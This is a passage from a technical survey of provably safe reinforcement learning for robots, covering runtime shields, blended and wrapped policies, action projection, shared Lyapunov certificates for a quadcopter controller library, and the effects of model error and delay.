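By itself, the third step could steer the robot into a wall, so within a set distance of a wall, the program gradually replaces the new velocity with its component along the old one, until only that component remains at the wall. Since V falls along the old path, the component points the same way as the old velocity, which already pointed away from the wall. The first policy is safe because its harmonic function gives a velocity that points inwards at every wall, and each later policy keeps this property.

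Without an outside influence such as a water current, learning can change the robot's speed at the wall but not its direction. When α = β, at a point on the wall D metres from the goal, each update changes the speed from s to (s + D²/s)/2. For D = 3 and an initial speed of 1, the speed becomes 5, then 3.4, then 3.02, quickly approaching the optimal speed of 3.

Rousseas and colleagues prove that every policy in this sequence is safe and reaches the goal from every starting point, with or without a current. Without a current, each policy's cost is also no higher than the previous policy's from any starting point. With a current, the cost may rise from some starting points.

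A free-standing obstacle would leave at least one starting point from which the robot never reaches the goal. The program therefore uses a thin artificial barrier to join each free-standing obstacle to the outer wall, either directly or through another obstacle. It places the barrier where the original harmonic policy would have led the robot to a saddle point. The robot cannot cross the barrier, even if that would be the shortest route.

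The proof assumes the exact gradient of V, but the program uses an estimate. At the wall, the safety argument holds even with large errors, as long as the estimated gradient correctly gives V as decreasing along the old velocity. Away from the walls, the argument that the robot reaches the goal does not tolerate such errors, so with the trained networks, arrival has been observed but not proven.

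Like the 1993 proof, this one relies on the direction of motion at the walls and does not cover a robot with momentum. Unlike the 1993 learner, the new one trains entirely on a model before the robot moves. It also has much more freedom in open space, which seems to lower the cost. On one map, the highest cost over all starting points was 16 with the new method and 20 with an earlier method from the same group, which combined harmonic terms with position-dependent weights. Constant weights did considerably worse than either.

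Training took 6.5 minutes for a room with one obstacle and 209 minutes for a maze. Dividing a map into regions and processing them in parallel was faster but raised the highest cost by about 10%. In a detailed simulation, a wheeled KUKA youBot reached its goal from all four starting positions within about 25 seconds. Rousseas and colleagues report no tests on a physical robot. They expect computation to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, which would make the method hard to apply to an arm with seven joints.

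*Harmonic-Based Optimal Motion Planning in Constrained Workspaces Using Reinforcement Learning* (2021) combined harmonic functions with reinforcement learning and proofs of safety and convergence. *Optimal Motion Planning in Unknown Workspaces Using Integral Reinforcement Learning* addressed workspaces that the robot has no map of in advance. *Harmonic Control Lyapunov Barrier Functions for Constrained Optimal Control with Reach-Avoid Specifications* (2023) uses a harmonic function as a certificate and builds the safety conditions into its boundary values, because certificates from earlier neural methods did not cover all of the unsafe region. Rousseas (2025), in *Reactive Solutions to Optimal Motion Planning for Mobile Robots using Reinforcement Learning*, extends the study of velocity fields to moving surroundings, disturbances and the higher-order models that a robot with momentum requires.

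## Letting an unverified learner share control with a verified policy

From about 2018, many researchers let a neural network propose any action and used a verified policy or a runtime filter to limit what the robot did, instead of restricting the policy class. Perkins and Barto's rule for the robot arm had already worked this way, since A₁ took over whenever another controller failed to lower L.

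The network can propose actions that lie outside every mixture of verified policies, such as harder braking. Engineers only have to verify the backup, so they can change the network, the reward or the learning algorithm without writing a new proof. But the robot depends on a check that has to run at every step, and a network trained with the check in place may never learn to be safe without it.

### Simulating the backup before each action

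Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, described a filter that tests each proposed action in simulation. It needs a backup policy and a set of invariant states, from which the backup is certain to keep the robot safe forever. For a wheeled robot, these could be all the states in which it stands still, clear of obstacles. At every step, the program does the following:

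1. It simulates one step of the learned policy.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the backup for up to N steps.
3. If the simulated backup reaches an invariant state without passing through an unsafe one, the robot carries out the learned action.
4. Otherwise, the robot carries out the backup's action.

Suppose a vehicle can accelerate or brake at 1 metre per second squared and updates its command every half second. The learned policy always accelerates towards a wall, and the backup always brakes.

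| Time | Distance to wall | Speed | Distance after accelerating | Needed to stop from there | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 3.20 m | 1.0 m/s | 2.58 m | 1.13 m | Accelerate |
| 0.5 s | 2.58 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.70 m | 2.00 m | Brake |
| 1.0 s | 1.95 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.33 m | 1.13 m | Accelerate |

The vehicle brakes for only one step before the learned policy regains control.

The safety proof is by induction. A state is recoverable if the backup can safely reach an invariant state from it within N steps. The robot is assumed to start in a recoverable state. If the learned action passes the check, the next state is also recoverable. If it fails, the robot takes one step along the backup's safe route, which also leads to a recoverable state. The robot therefore never enters an unsafe state.

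Bastani divides the backup policy into a recovery policy, which brings the robot near a safe resting state, and an equilibrium policy, which keeps it there. Only the equilibrium policy needs verification. The recovery policy can be another neural network because the program simulates it before relying on it. If the recovery policy is poor, the filter rejects more actions, but the robot stays safe.

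A poor recovery policy can still slow the robot down. In the earlier example, the 8-metre trip takes 6.3 seconds with a filter whose recovery policy brakes at only 0.5 metres per second squared, the same as with the best mixture. The filter keeps the robot slow enough for the recovery policy to stop it, so the learned policy cannot benefit from being able to brake harder. If the recovery policy brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the motors' limit, the trip takes about 4 seconds. Unlike with mixing, an engineer can make this improvement by training a better recovery policy, without a new proof.

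Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart that had to move right while keeping a pole within 0.15 radians of upright. Without the filter, the learned policy was safe in runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, but in runs of 1,000 steps almost none of the states it visited were safe. With the filter, every state visited in the longer runs was safe. A version with no recovery policy was also safe, but the cart barely moved. The proof did not strictly cover this experiment, because Bastani used a polynomial approximation of the cart's dynamics to compute the invariant states.

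The filter simulates up to N steps for every decision. If it runs out of time, it can treat the action as unsafe and use the backup. Bastani argues that checking one state at a time takes much less computation than verifying every state in advance, which can take time exponential in the number of state variables. The method assumes an exact, deterministic model and accurate perception of obstacles.

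### Blending a safe controller with a learned one

In 2024, Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, introduced RL-AR, which blends the two policies instead of switching between them. The action is

β(s)a_safe(s) + [1 − β(s)]a_learned(s),

where β(s) lies between 0 and 1. This is the 1993 formula with an unverified neural network in place of one of the base policies. The safe action comes from a model predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead on an estimated model, subject to safety limits, and carries out only the first step of each plan. At the start of training β is close to 1 everywhere. The algorithm then adjusts it in each state to raise the estimated reward.

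Verifying only one of the two policies does not make the blend safe. In the earlier braking example, a robot had to brake at 1.8 metres per second squared or more and could brake at up to 2. If the safe controller has weight β and brakes at 2 while the network accelerates at 2, the blend brakes at 2β − 2(1 − β) = 4β − 2, which is enough only if β is at least 0.95. If the safe controller brakes at exactly 1.8, any weight on the network makes the blend unsafe. A guarantee would need a limit on the network's weight in every state, which RL-AR does not have.

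The guarantees that Tian and colleagues prove are about reward. The blend's expected total reward differs from the safe controller's by at most a constant times (1 − β) times the difference between the two actions. The constant can be very large. It is 10,000 with 100 states, a discount factor of 0.9, rewards between −1 and 1, and both of the theorem's smoothness constants equal to 1. At β = 0.99, two actions that differ by 1 then give a bound of 100, although total rewards in this example can never differ by more than 20. Tian and colleagues also show that if the learned policy becomes optimal, the best value of β is 0, which gives the unverified network complete control.

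The experiments went better than this theory suggests. The four tasks were two simulations of blood-sugar control, a chemical reactor, and a pole on a cart. RL-AR had no failures in the first 100 training episodes of any task, in any of five repetitions. The same learning algorithm without the safe controller failed in 19 to 99 of the 100 episodes on average, depending on the task. After training, RL-AR earned more reward than the safe controller in every task.

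Safety still depended on the estimated model. Tian and colleagues varied two parameters of a simulated patient, and failures occurred only when both were at most three-eighths of the values the controller assumed. In the worst cases, all 100 episodes failed. The safe controller caused these failures because its model was wrong.

### Staying close to a tested policy

*SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) needs no model. It tests a base policy many times and then limits how far a new policy can depart from it. Both policies assign probabilities to actions, and the new policy can make any action at most α times as likely as the base policy does. If the base policy accelerates with probability 0.1 in some state and α is 1.12, the new policy can accelerate there with probability at most 0.112.

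Each step can therefore make a particular run at most α times as likely, and T steps can make it at most αᵀ times as likely. This applies to every run that violates the safety requirement, so

ε_new ≤ ε_base × αᵀ,

where ε is the probability of a violation.

In the experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal within 21 steps without entering a hazardous area. From about 10,000 runs, Cloete and colleagues concluded with very high confidence that the base policy failed in at most 0.9% of runs. For α = 1.12, the bound is 0.009 × 1.12²¹, or about 10%. For α = 1.25, it is about 98%, which is practically useless. Longer runs leave even less freedom, since keeping the bound at 10% over 100 steps would require an α of no more than about 1.024.

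At every step, during and after training, a program enforces the limit by replacing the learned policy with the closest permitted one. At α = 1.12, the average successful run shortened by only 2.1%, from 14.0 to 13.7 steps. But the bound was very cautious. When Cloete and colleagues trained the policy under the limit with α = 100, runs became 14% shorter, and 1,000 test runs still indicated a violation probability of at most about 2.5%. That figure comes from testing the finished policy, whereas the formula gives a bound before the new policy has run.

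A bound of 10% per run still allows about 100 violations in 1,000 training runs, which may be too many for a physical robot. To keep T small, Cloete and colleagues also made the robot update its commands a tenth as often as usual, which would slow its reactions to anything unexpected.

### Inheriting a probability of reaching the goal

The CALF wrapper, from *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, switches between a learned policy and a fallback policy that is known to reach the goal. It records the highest value estimate the learned policy has assigned to any state so far in the run. If the current state's estimate exceeds this record by at least a fixed amount ν, the learned policy acts. Otherwise, the learned policy acts with probability pλᵗ at step t, where λ is slightly below 1, and the fallback acts the rest of the time.

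Under this rule, the learned policy acts only finitely often. If the estimate starts at −40 and cannot exceed 0, and ν is 0.01, it can exceed the record by at least ν at most 4,000 times. The learned policy's other uses eventually stop too, because their probabilities have a finite sum. After that, the fallback has permanent control, so the combined policy reaches the goal with at least the fallback's known probability.

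The proof does not guarantee that the robot avoids collisions. The learned policy might drive the robot into a wall before the fallback takes over, and the theorem effectively assumes that this cannot do lasting damage. It requires the fallback to reach the goal from *every* state with at least a certain probability, say 95%, but a robot that has crashed beyond recovery has no chance of reaching it.

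The guarantee can also take a long time to have any effect. The experiments, on a pendulum and a pole on a cart, used λ = 0.9999. In the setting that relied most on the learned policy, p was 0.95, so after 1,000 steps the learned policy still acted with a probability of at least 86%. The chance that it would ever be randomly chosen again falls below 1% only after about 138,000 steps. For the cart, this is 46 minutes, whereas each test run lasted 20 seconds. When the learned policy was only partly trained, some runs in this setting ended before reaching the goal, while all runs with p = 0 reached it.

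*Multi-CALF* (Malaniya, Bolychev and colleagues, 2025) gives both policies a value estimate and lets the learned one act only when its estimate has improved by a larger proportion than the other's. Even then, the learned policy acts only with probability pλᵗ at step t, so the same proof applies. With the values used in the paper's experiment, p = 0.8 and λ = 0.99, the probability that the learned policy never acts again is at least 59% after 500 steps and 99.7% after 1,000. If the guaranteed policy can reach the goal within 100 steps from any state the robot may be in after those 1,000 steps, the robot gets there within 1,100 steps with probability at least 99.7%. The published bound multiplies 1,000 by 100 instead of adding them, which gives 100,000 steps.

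In a simulation of a one-legged hopping robot, the combination earned an average of 1,719 points, compared with 1,684 and 1,632 for the two policies alone. However, the policy in the guaranteed role was an ordinary trained network, and Malaniya and colleagues gave no proof that it reaches any goal, so the experiment tests performance but not the guarantee. With these settings, the other policy acts in at most 80 of the 1,000 steps on average.

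### Replacing, projecting or masking unsafe actions

Krasowski and colleagues found 47 papers on reinforcement learning with hard safety guarantees and divided the methods into three groups. Action replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, which may come from a backup policy or be drawn at random. Action projection uses the safe action closest to the one the learner proposed. Action masking lets the learner choose only among safe actions, as the vertex networks described earlier do.

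Suppose actions range from −1 to 1, and only those between −0.5 and 0.5 are safe. If the learner proposes 0.8, replacement might execute −0.2, while projection executes 0.5. The masking method in the benchmark shrinks the whole range to fit the safe one, so 0.8 becomes 0.4. It also changes 0.4 to 0.2, although 0.4 was already safe.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on a simulated pendulum and a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) that could move only in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms, repeated each configuration ten times, and gave each method the same set of safe states. All three methods stayed safe throughout, while the unrestricted learners still violated the limits after their training levelled off. On the quadrotor, replacement earned the highest average reward and needed the fewest interventions.

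Projection was harder to use because small numerical errors sometimes left the optimization problem without a solution, so it needed a backup anyway. It also puts the action on the edge of the safe set, which often leaves few safe actions at the next step. Masking worked well with a short list of actions, but for continuous actions it could handle only box-shaped sets with the same centre as the full action range.

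A learner can come to depend on its filter. If the filter removes the consequences of unsafe proposals, the learner has little reason to stop making them. In the benchmark, Krasowski and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward each time the filter intervened. On the quadrotor, the penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection, and the average reward was higher than that of the unrestricted learners. The benchmark covered only two fairly simple balancing tasks, so the ranking may differ for a robot moving among obstacles.

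### Training with the filter in place

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, use projection but avoid cases where the projection has no solution. Like Bastani, they verify only a small set of states around a resting point or steady motion, and a simple controller that keeps the robot in that set. They then train in two phases.

In the first phase, a neural network learns to bring the robot safely into this set as quickly as possible. Its reward is βᴺ if the robot arrives after N steps, with β now a fixed number below 1, and zero if the robot violates a limit on the way. In the second phase, another network learns the task. At every step, the program simulates the backup and calculates how the proposed action would change the safety margins along the simulated route. Barrier inequalities limit how quickly each margin may shrink, and the program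 executes the permitted action closest to the proposed one. The backup's own action always satisfies the inequalities, so in theory at least one action is always permitted.

Yun and colleagues tested the method, PS2-RL, on two simulated tasks. In one, a vehicle had to follow a path that repeatedly left its permitted lane. In the other, a quadrotor with a ten-dimensional state had to fly a vertical loop that peaked half a metre above the permitted height. A good policy should follow each path as closely as the limits allow. The table covers 10 trained policies per method, each tested in 1,000 episodes.

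| Method | Vehicle: safe episodes | Vehicle: sideways error | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High penalty for violations, no filter | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Filter with a fixed barrier function | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
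| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

The learned backup roughly halved the error in both tasks because it could recover from more states. Near the height limit, it recovered the quadrotor from 69% of the relevant states, compared with 36% for the hand-designed backup. Model predictive shielding violated the lane limit in about 2% of episodes. Bastani's theorem rules out such violations, so at least one of its assumptions did not hold in the test.

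When Yun and colleagues removed the filter from the trained quadrotor policy, the proportion of safe episodes fell from 100% to zero. The network had probably learned to follow the loop but not to stay within the height limit, because the filter enforced it. When they trained a network without a filter and added one afterwards, every episode was safe, but the tracking errors were 41% to 45% larger than when the network was trained with the filter.

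The filter took between 0.34 and 0.82 milliseconds per decision on a graphics processor. Adding two walls to the quadrotor task nearly tripled the number of inequalities, from 110 to 312, but increased the decision time by only about a third. The guarantee, like Bastani's, assumes a known, deterministic model. It also holds only if the program updates its commands quickly enough and checks enough points along the simulated route.

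### What each approach must verify, and when

Mixing requires more proof in advance, because every base policy has to satisfy the same certificate, but libraries of controllers built this way then need no filter. The alternatives need less proof in advance but more computation while the robot moves, and some guarantee much less.

| Approach | Before operation | At every step | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
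| Mixing policies that share a certificate | Prove that every base policy satisfies it and that mixing preserves it | Keep the weights within the permitted range | Safety for every permitted choice of weights |
| Bastani; Yun and colleagues | Prove that one controller keeps the robot in a small safe set | Simulate the backup and check the proposed action | Safety if the model is accurate |
| Tian and colleagues | Build a safe controller from an estimated model | Plan the safe action; the blend itself is unchecked | A bound on the change in reward, none on safety |
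| Cloete and colleagues | Test the base policy in thousands of runs | Limit how much likelier any action becomes | A bound on the probability of a violation |
| *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*; Malaniya and colleagues | Show that one policy reaches the goal from every state | Compare value estimates and reduce the learner's share | Eventual arrival with a known probability, nothing about collisions |

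## One certificate for a whole library of controllers

A learner can switch freely between controllers, without a runtime filter, if one certificate covers them all. Perkins and Barto derived such a certificate by hand from the energy of a pendulum. For linear controllers, a computer can search for one. In 2026, a group at the University of Arizona found one this way for 81 controllers of a simulated quadcopter and trained a neural network to switch between them in flight.

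### One matrix for every controller

Let z be the list of errors that the controllers should bring to zero. Under linear controller i, the errors change as ż = Aᵢz, where the matrix Aᵢ combines the robot's dynamics with the controller's gains. A quadratic Lyapunov function has the form V = zᵀPz, where P is a symmetric, positive definite matrix. By the product rule, V changes at the rate

dV/dt = żᵀPz + zᵀPż = zᵀ(AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ)z.

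Now suppose that a single P satisfies

AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ ⪯ −Q for every controller i,

where Q is also positive definite. The symbol ⪯ means that, for every z, the left side gives a value no greater than the right side does. V then falls at a rate of at least zᵀQz, whichever controller is active. The errors do not jump at a switch, and V does not jump either, because every controller uses the same P. V therefore falls throughout the run, in whatever order and however quickly the learner switches.

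The two stable policies with an unstable average, described earlier, had a coupling of 10 between the errors x and y. With a coupling of 1, policy 1 gives ẋ = −x + y and ẏ = −y, and policy 2 gives ẋ = −x and ẏ = x − y. Let V = x² + y², which means that P is the identity matrix. Under either policy,

dV/dt = −2x² + 2xy − 2y² = −V − (x − y)²,

so V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t) under any switching pattern. With a coupling of 10, the middle term becomes 20xy, and V rises at a rate of 16 when x = y = 1.

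The inequality also covers blends. If the controllers have weights wᵢ that are non-negative and sum to one, the blend has the matrix A = w₁A₁ + … + wₙAₙ, and

AᵀP + PA = Σwᵢ(AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ) ⪯ −ΣwᵢQ = −Q.

The weights may change with the state or with time, as with the shared barrier inequality. *Stability of Fractional Order Switching Systems* (2012) credits the result to a 1994 work by Boyd and colleagues.

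Shorten, Wirth and colleagues (2007) point out in *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems* that if a blend of controllers is unstable, the controllers cannot share any Lyapunov function, quadratic or not, because switching quickly between them approximates the blend.

### Searching for the matrix

The conditions on P are linear matrix inequalities, so standard convex optimisation programs can find a suitable P or show that none exists. Shorten and colleagues note that the method becomes ineffective for very large numbers of controllers.

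A simpler test works for two stable controllers and two errors. A shared P exists exactly when neither A₁A₂ nor A₁A₂⁻¹ has a negative real eigenvalue. In the example with coupling c, the eigenvalues of A₁A₂ are always positive. Those of A₁A₂⁻¹ have a product of 1 and a sum of 2 − c², so they are real and negative once c reaches 2. The equal blend also stops being stable at c = 2, so for this pair the test doesn't reject any coupling at which that blend is stable.

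Other pairs fail the test because they have no shared P, even though no switching pattern can make the system unstable. Liberzon describes one that Dayawansa and Martin published in 1999. They found the worst switching pattern by always following whichever controller pointed further outwards, and even then the state was closer to the origin after each turn around it. Any set of linear controllers that is exponentially stable under arbitrary switching does have some shared Lyapunov function, but Shorten and colleagues report that its level curves can be arbitrarily complicated.

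### Separate certificates and waiting times

Every stable linear controller has a quadratic Lyapunov function of its own, but a collection of separate functions does not cover switching. In the example with a coupling of 10, suitable functions for the two policies are

V₁ = 0.5x² + 5xy + 25.5y² and V₂ = 25.5x² + 5xy + 0.5y².

V₁ and V₂ each fall at the rate x² + y² under their own policies. Suppose the robot is following policy 1 and has reached x = 1, y = 0, where V₁ is 0.5. If it switches to policy 2, the relevant function becomes V₂, which is 25.5 at the same point. Policy 2's certificate guarantees only that V₂ will not rise above 25.5, which allows y to grow to 10. The next switch can loosen the limit again.

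The errors still vanish if each controller runs for long enough, as in the earlier example with 4-second turns. The minimum wait between switches is called the dwell time. Shorten and colleagues describe a rule by Morse that keeps each controller active until all errors are certain to be smaller than when that controller took over. For this pair, the rule gives a dwell time of about 3.6 seconds.

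In safe learning, waiting keeps the robot from changing controllers quickly when conditions change, and the errors might still grow enough at first to take the robot out of its safe set.

### Gains for a quadcopter

A quadcopter's rotors push only along the axis of its body, so it has to tilt to move sideways. The Arizona controllers handle this with dynamic inversion. The program uses a model of the drone to calculate the thrust and torques that produce a desired snap, the fourth derivative of position. If the model is exact, the program can treat each direction of movement separately, as if it commanded the snap directly.

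The error state then has 14 components: the errors in position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the third derivative of position) along three axes, plus the yaw angle and its rate of change. Each controller computes the snap and the yaw acceleration as weighted sums of these errors. The weights, called gains, determine how fast the errors decay.

In *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (April 2026), Tsai, Zahed and colleagues trained a deep Q-network, a neural-network version of Q-learning, to select a drone's gains from a fixed list. They claimed that every policy that selects from this list keeps the drone in one safe set. But their proof gives each gain setting k its own matrix P(k), so the safe set, where V is at most ρ, changes with the gains. The proof therefore covers a drone that keeps one setting for the whole flight, but not one that switches. They also made the learner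 hold each setting for a minimum time, but did not derive that time from the certificates.

They tested four ways of choosing gains, with 40 simulated flights of 10 seconds for each.

| Choice of gains | Mean switches per flight | Mean total reward | Largest pitch angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 27 | −1,873 | 0.314 rad |
| Learned policy, 10% random choices | 206 | −1,914 | 0.314 rad |
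| Learned policy, 30% random choices | 515 | −2,143 | 0.320 rad |
| Random choices only | 987 | −2,353 | 0.328 rad |

No flight ended unsafely. The random policy switched settings in almost all of the 1,000 time steps, so it usually held each setting for only one step, but this rapid switching barely increased the tilt. The result is encouraging but does not replace the missing proof, because a policy that fails in 7% of flights would still have about a 5% chance of completing 40 flights without a failure.

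*Online Reinforcement Learning for Safe Gain Scheduling in Nonlinear Quadrotor Control* (Zahed, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the same month, correctly defines the library as gains that all keep the *same* set invariant. However, it does not report checking that one P works for every setting in its table.

The gaps in April may have been in the proofs rather than the controllers. The gain limits that Zahed and colleagues list correspond to vertical errors that decay at rates of 2, 3, 4 and 5 per second, with all four rates multiplied by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2. The group used the same range of factors in September and did find a shared P.

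### The invariant ellipsoid

In the September paper, *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, each of the three axes can have a speed factor of 0.8, 1 or 1.2, and yaw has three settings, which gives 3⁴ = 81 controllers. A program searched for the P that satisfied all 81 inequalities by the widest margin, which was 0.00607 after an allowance for numerical error. Because this margin is positive, one certificate covers the whole library, and the learner needs no minimum holding time or safety penalty.

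By the earlier calculation, the certificate also covers every blend of the 81 controllers. But a blend is different from an intermediate setting, because one of the gains is proportional to the speed factor and another to its square. An equal blend of controllers with factors 0.8 and 1 has an average factor of 0.9 and an average square of 0.82, but the square of 0.9 is 0.81. No blend of the three factors gives both 0.9 and 0.81, so a designer who wanted to add a controller with factor 0.9 would have to check it separately.

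A falling V alone is not enough for a safe set, because the drone follows a moving reference point whose snap disturbs the errors. When the errors are small, this disturbance can make V rise. The safe set therefore has to be large enough for the controllers to overcome the disturbance at its edge, but small enough to respect the limits on the errors.

In the example with a coupling of 1, suppose a disturbance can push the errors in any direction at a speed of up to 0.1. V then changes at a rate of at most −r² + 0.2r, where r is the distance from the origin, so it cannot rise when r is 0.2 or more. If the designer requires |x| ≤ 0.5 and |y| ≤ 0.3, the largest circle that fits has a radius of 0.3. Any circle with a radius between 0.2 and 0.3 is therefore forward invariant under every switching pattern and stays within the limits.

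With 14 errors and a general P, the circle becomes an ellipsoid, the set of states where zᵀPz ≤ ρ. On this ellipsoid, error number l can be at most √(ρ(P⁻¹)ₗₗ). If the designer's limit for that error is z̄ₗ, the ellipsoid fits within all the limits when

ρ ≤ z̄ₗ²/(P⁻¹)ₗₗ for every l.

The size of the disturbance sets a lower limit on ρ. If ρ lies between this limit and the upper one, a drone that starts inside the ellipsoid stays inside it, and its errors stay within the designer's bounds.

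"Safe" in this theorem means only that the errors are bounded, and the bounds can be loose. The test flights started with position errors of up to 5 centimetres along each horizontal axis and 3 centimetres vertically, and velocity errors of up to 4 centimetres per second along each axis. At the worst combination of these errors, V was 0.114% of ρ. V grows with the square of the errors, so errors about 30 times as large would still lie in the ellipsoid, and would put the drone about 2.3 metres from its reference point, twice the length of the whole test flight.

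The drone could be 89 centimetres below its reference. At the start of a flight, when the reference is 1 metre above the ground, the drone could therefore be at a height of 11 centimetres, and the tests count anything below 15 centimetres as unsafe. The theorem does not account for obstacles. To use it near a wall, a designer would have to plan a path that leaves room for the whole ellipsoid, or find a smaller ellipsoid.

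The theorem also assumes an exact model, no delay, motors that never reach their limits, and a drone that stays away from attitudes where the inversion fails.

### Flights inside the certified set

The group tested the library in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In each 10-second flight, the drone had to move about 1.1 metres and then hover. By 3.66 seconds, it had to be within 10 centimetres of its target and moving at no more than 0.2 metres per second. A flight counted as physically safe if the drone stayed at least 15 centimetres above the ground, moved no more than 6 metres sideways and tilted by no more than 1.05 radians (60°).

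The deep Q-network first learned to imitate a teacher and then trained by reinforcement learning for 60,000 decisions. It chose one of the 81 controllers every tenth of a second. The group repeated the training five times with different random seeds.

To test the certificate near its limits, the researchers started flights from 100 states where V was between 5% and 90% of ρ. From each state, they flew the drone with a fixed controller, each of the five trained networks, and random switching. In all 700 flights, V never exceeded ρ, the drone stayed physically safe, and no motor command reached its limit. The largest tilt was 0.633 radians (about 36°). These flights support the assumption that the inversion works throughout the ellipsoid, but they do not prove it for every state.

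On the normal task, the learned policy reduced the average hover error by 17.93%, from 13.3 to 10.9 millimetres, compared with a fixed controller that used the middle setting on every axis. The drone also arrived 9 milliseconds earlier. In 40 new scenarios, the policy reduced the error by 18.65%. When the drone had to hold each controller for at least 0.2 seconds instead of 0.1, it switched 46% less often and still had a 16.59% smaller error.

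The improvement is consistent but only about 2.4 millimetres. The group chose the fixed controller before the tests because it was in the middle of the library, not because it was the best of the 81. A better fixed setting might have achieved some of this improvement without any learning.

### A library that failed the shared test

The group then built a comparison library with speed factors of 0.6, 1 and 1.6. Each of its 81 controllers is stable by itself, but the best margin the program found for a shared P was −1.56 × 10⁻⁵. Because this is negative, the library has no certificate of this kind, although another kind might exist. The group trained a second set of networks to switch between these controllers.

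Under normal conditions, the missing certificate made no visible difference, and every flight was safe. The group then added wind, sensor noise, a sensing delay of 60 milliseconds, and errors in the modelled mass, inertia and motor strength. One test combined all of these, with wind at 1.5 metres per second. In each condition, the fixed controller made 40 flights and each learned method made 200. The hover error covers only flights that reached the target and stayed there.

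| Condition | On time: fixed | On time: certified | On time: comparison | Hover error: fixed | Hover error: certified | Hover error: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100% | 100% | 100% | 13 mm | 11 mm | 12 mm |
| Wind, 2 m/s | 100% | 82% | 100% | 125 mm | 99 mm | 125 mm |
| Model errors | 20% | 22.5% | 6.5% | 39 mm | 50 mm | 36 mm |
| Sensor noise | 100% | 100% | 100% | 14 mm | 11 mm | 13 mm |
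| 60 ms delay | 100% | 100% | 81.5% | 14 mm | 13 mm | 330 mm |
| Combined | 10% | 12.5% | 0% | 89 mm | 83 mm | None arrived |

The fixed controller and the certified library were physically safe in every flight in the table. The comparison library was also safe in the first four conditions, but it was safe in only 2% of flights with the delay and in no flights in the combined test. In stronger wind, all the policies stayed safe but fell behind schedule, and none arrived on time at 3 metres per second.

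The difference under delay may come from the controllers' speed rather than from the certificate. The certificate assumes that there is no delay. The comparison library's fastest controllers have a speed factor of 1.6 instead of 1.2, and fast controllers tolerate less delay.

An engineer can estimate a linear controller's delay tolerance from its phase margin, which measures how far the corrections can lag before they start to reinforce the error. With the vertical decay rates from Zahed and colleagues' table and a speed factor of 1, the phase margin is 1.21 radians at 14.1 radians per second, so the drone tolerates a delay of about 1.21/14.1 = 0.086 seconds. Multiplying all the decay rates by some factor divides the tolerance by the same factor.

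| Speed factor | Tolerated delay |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 107 ms |
| 1 | 86 ms |
| 1.2 | 71 ms |
| 1.6 | 54 ms |

The controller updates its commands only every 20 milliseconds, which adds an average delay of about 10 milliseconds. A sensing delay of 60 milliseconds therefore becomes a total delay of about 70 milliseconds, which is just within what the fastest certified controller can tolerate but well beyond the limit of the fastest comparison controller. If the September library uses the same decay rates, the comparison drone could lose control even if it never switches controllers.

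The timing of the failures fits this explanation. With the delay, the comparison drone reached its target on time in 81.5% of flights but was safe in only 2%, so in most flights it arrived on time but broke a safety limit. The September paper numbers the settings from 0 to 80 and gives 80 as the comparison library's setting for steady hovering. If the numbers run from slow to fast, this is the fastest setting on every axis.

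With a delay of 100 milliseconds, every policy was unsafe, including the fixed controller and those that used the certified library. This also agrees with the calculation, because this delay plus the 10 milliseconds from the updates exceeds the tolerance of even the slowest certified controller.

A fairer comparison would multiply the three uncertified speed factors by 0.75, which gives 0.45, 0.75 and 1.2. Slowing all the controllers by the same proportion does not affect whether a shared P exists, so the library would still fail the test. But its fastest controller would be no faster than the certified library's. If this library also lost control at 60 milliseconds, switching without a shared certificate would be a much more likely cause.

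## From the model to the machine: model error, sensing and moving obstacles

The certified quadcopter library became unsafe at a delay of 100 milliseconds because its proof assumed no delay. A proof about a policy class also depends on several other assumptions about the physical robot. The model has to describe the robot's motion closely enough, and the robot's state estimates have to be accurate and timely. The motors have to deliver the commanded actions, the map has to contain every obstacle, and the safe set has to exclude everything harmful.

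All the policies in the class share these assumptions, so if one assumption fails, they may all become unsafe at once, and the learner may have no safe choice of weights.

### How a margin absorbs model error

Suppose a robot has to stay within 1 metre of its path, and V is the square of its distance from the path. In the model, every base policy steers a robot that is 1 metre away back towards the path at 0.3 metres per second or more, so V falls by at least c = 2 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.6 per second. On the real floor, the wheels slip and the robot drifts outwards at up to 0.2 metres per second. This drift adds up to e = 2 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.4 per second to the rate of change of V. V still falls by at least 0.2 per second, so the robot stays within its limit. At a drift of 0.3, e equals c and no margin is left. At 0.4, V can rise by 0.2 per second and the robot can leave the safe set.

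The proof holds only while e stays below c at the edge of the safe set. For a class of mixtures, c is the rate of the slowest base policy, because the learner may give that policy all the weight. A mixture cannot do worse than this if the real robot's motion, like the model's, is affine in the action.

*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) tests a learned filter as model error grows. The filter assumes a friction coefficient of 1, at which a robot moving at 4 metres per second can stop in about 0.8 metres. At 0.7, the robot needs almost 1.2 metres. On 16 obstacle layouts, a planner without the filter was unsafe on 3 when friction was 0.85 and on 7 when it was 0.7. With the filter, it was unsafe on none at 0.85 and on 1 at 0.7.

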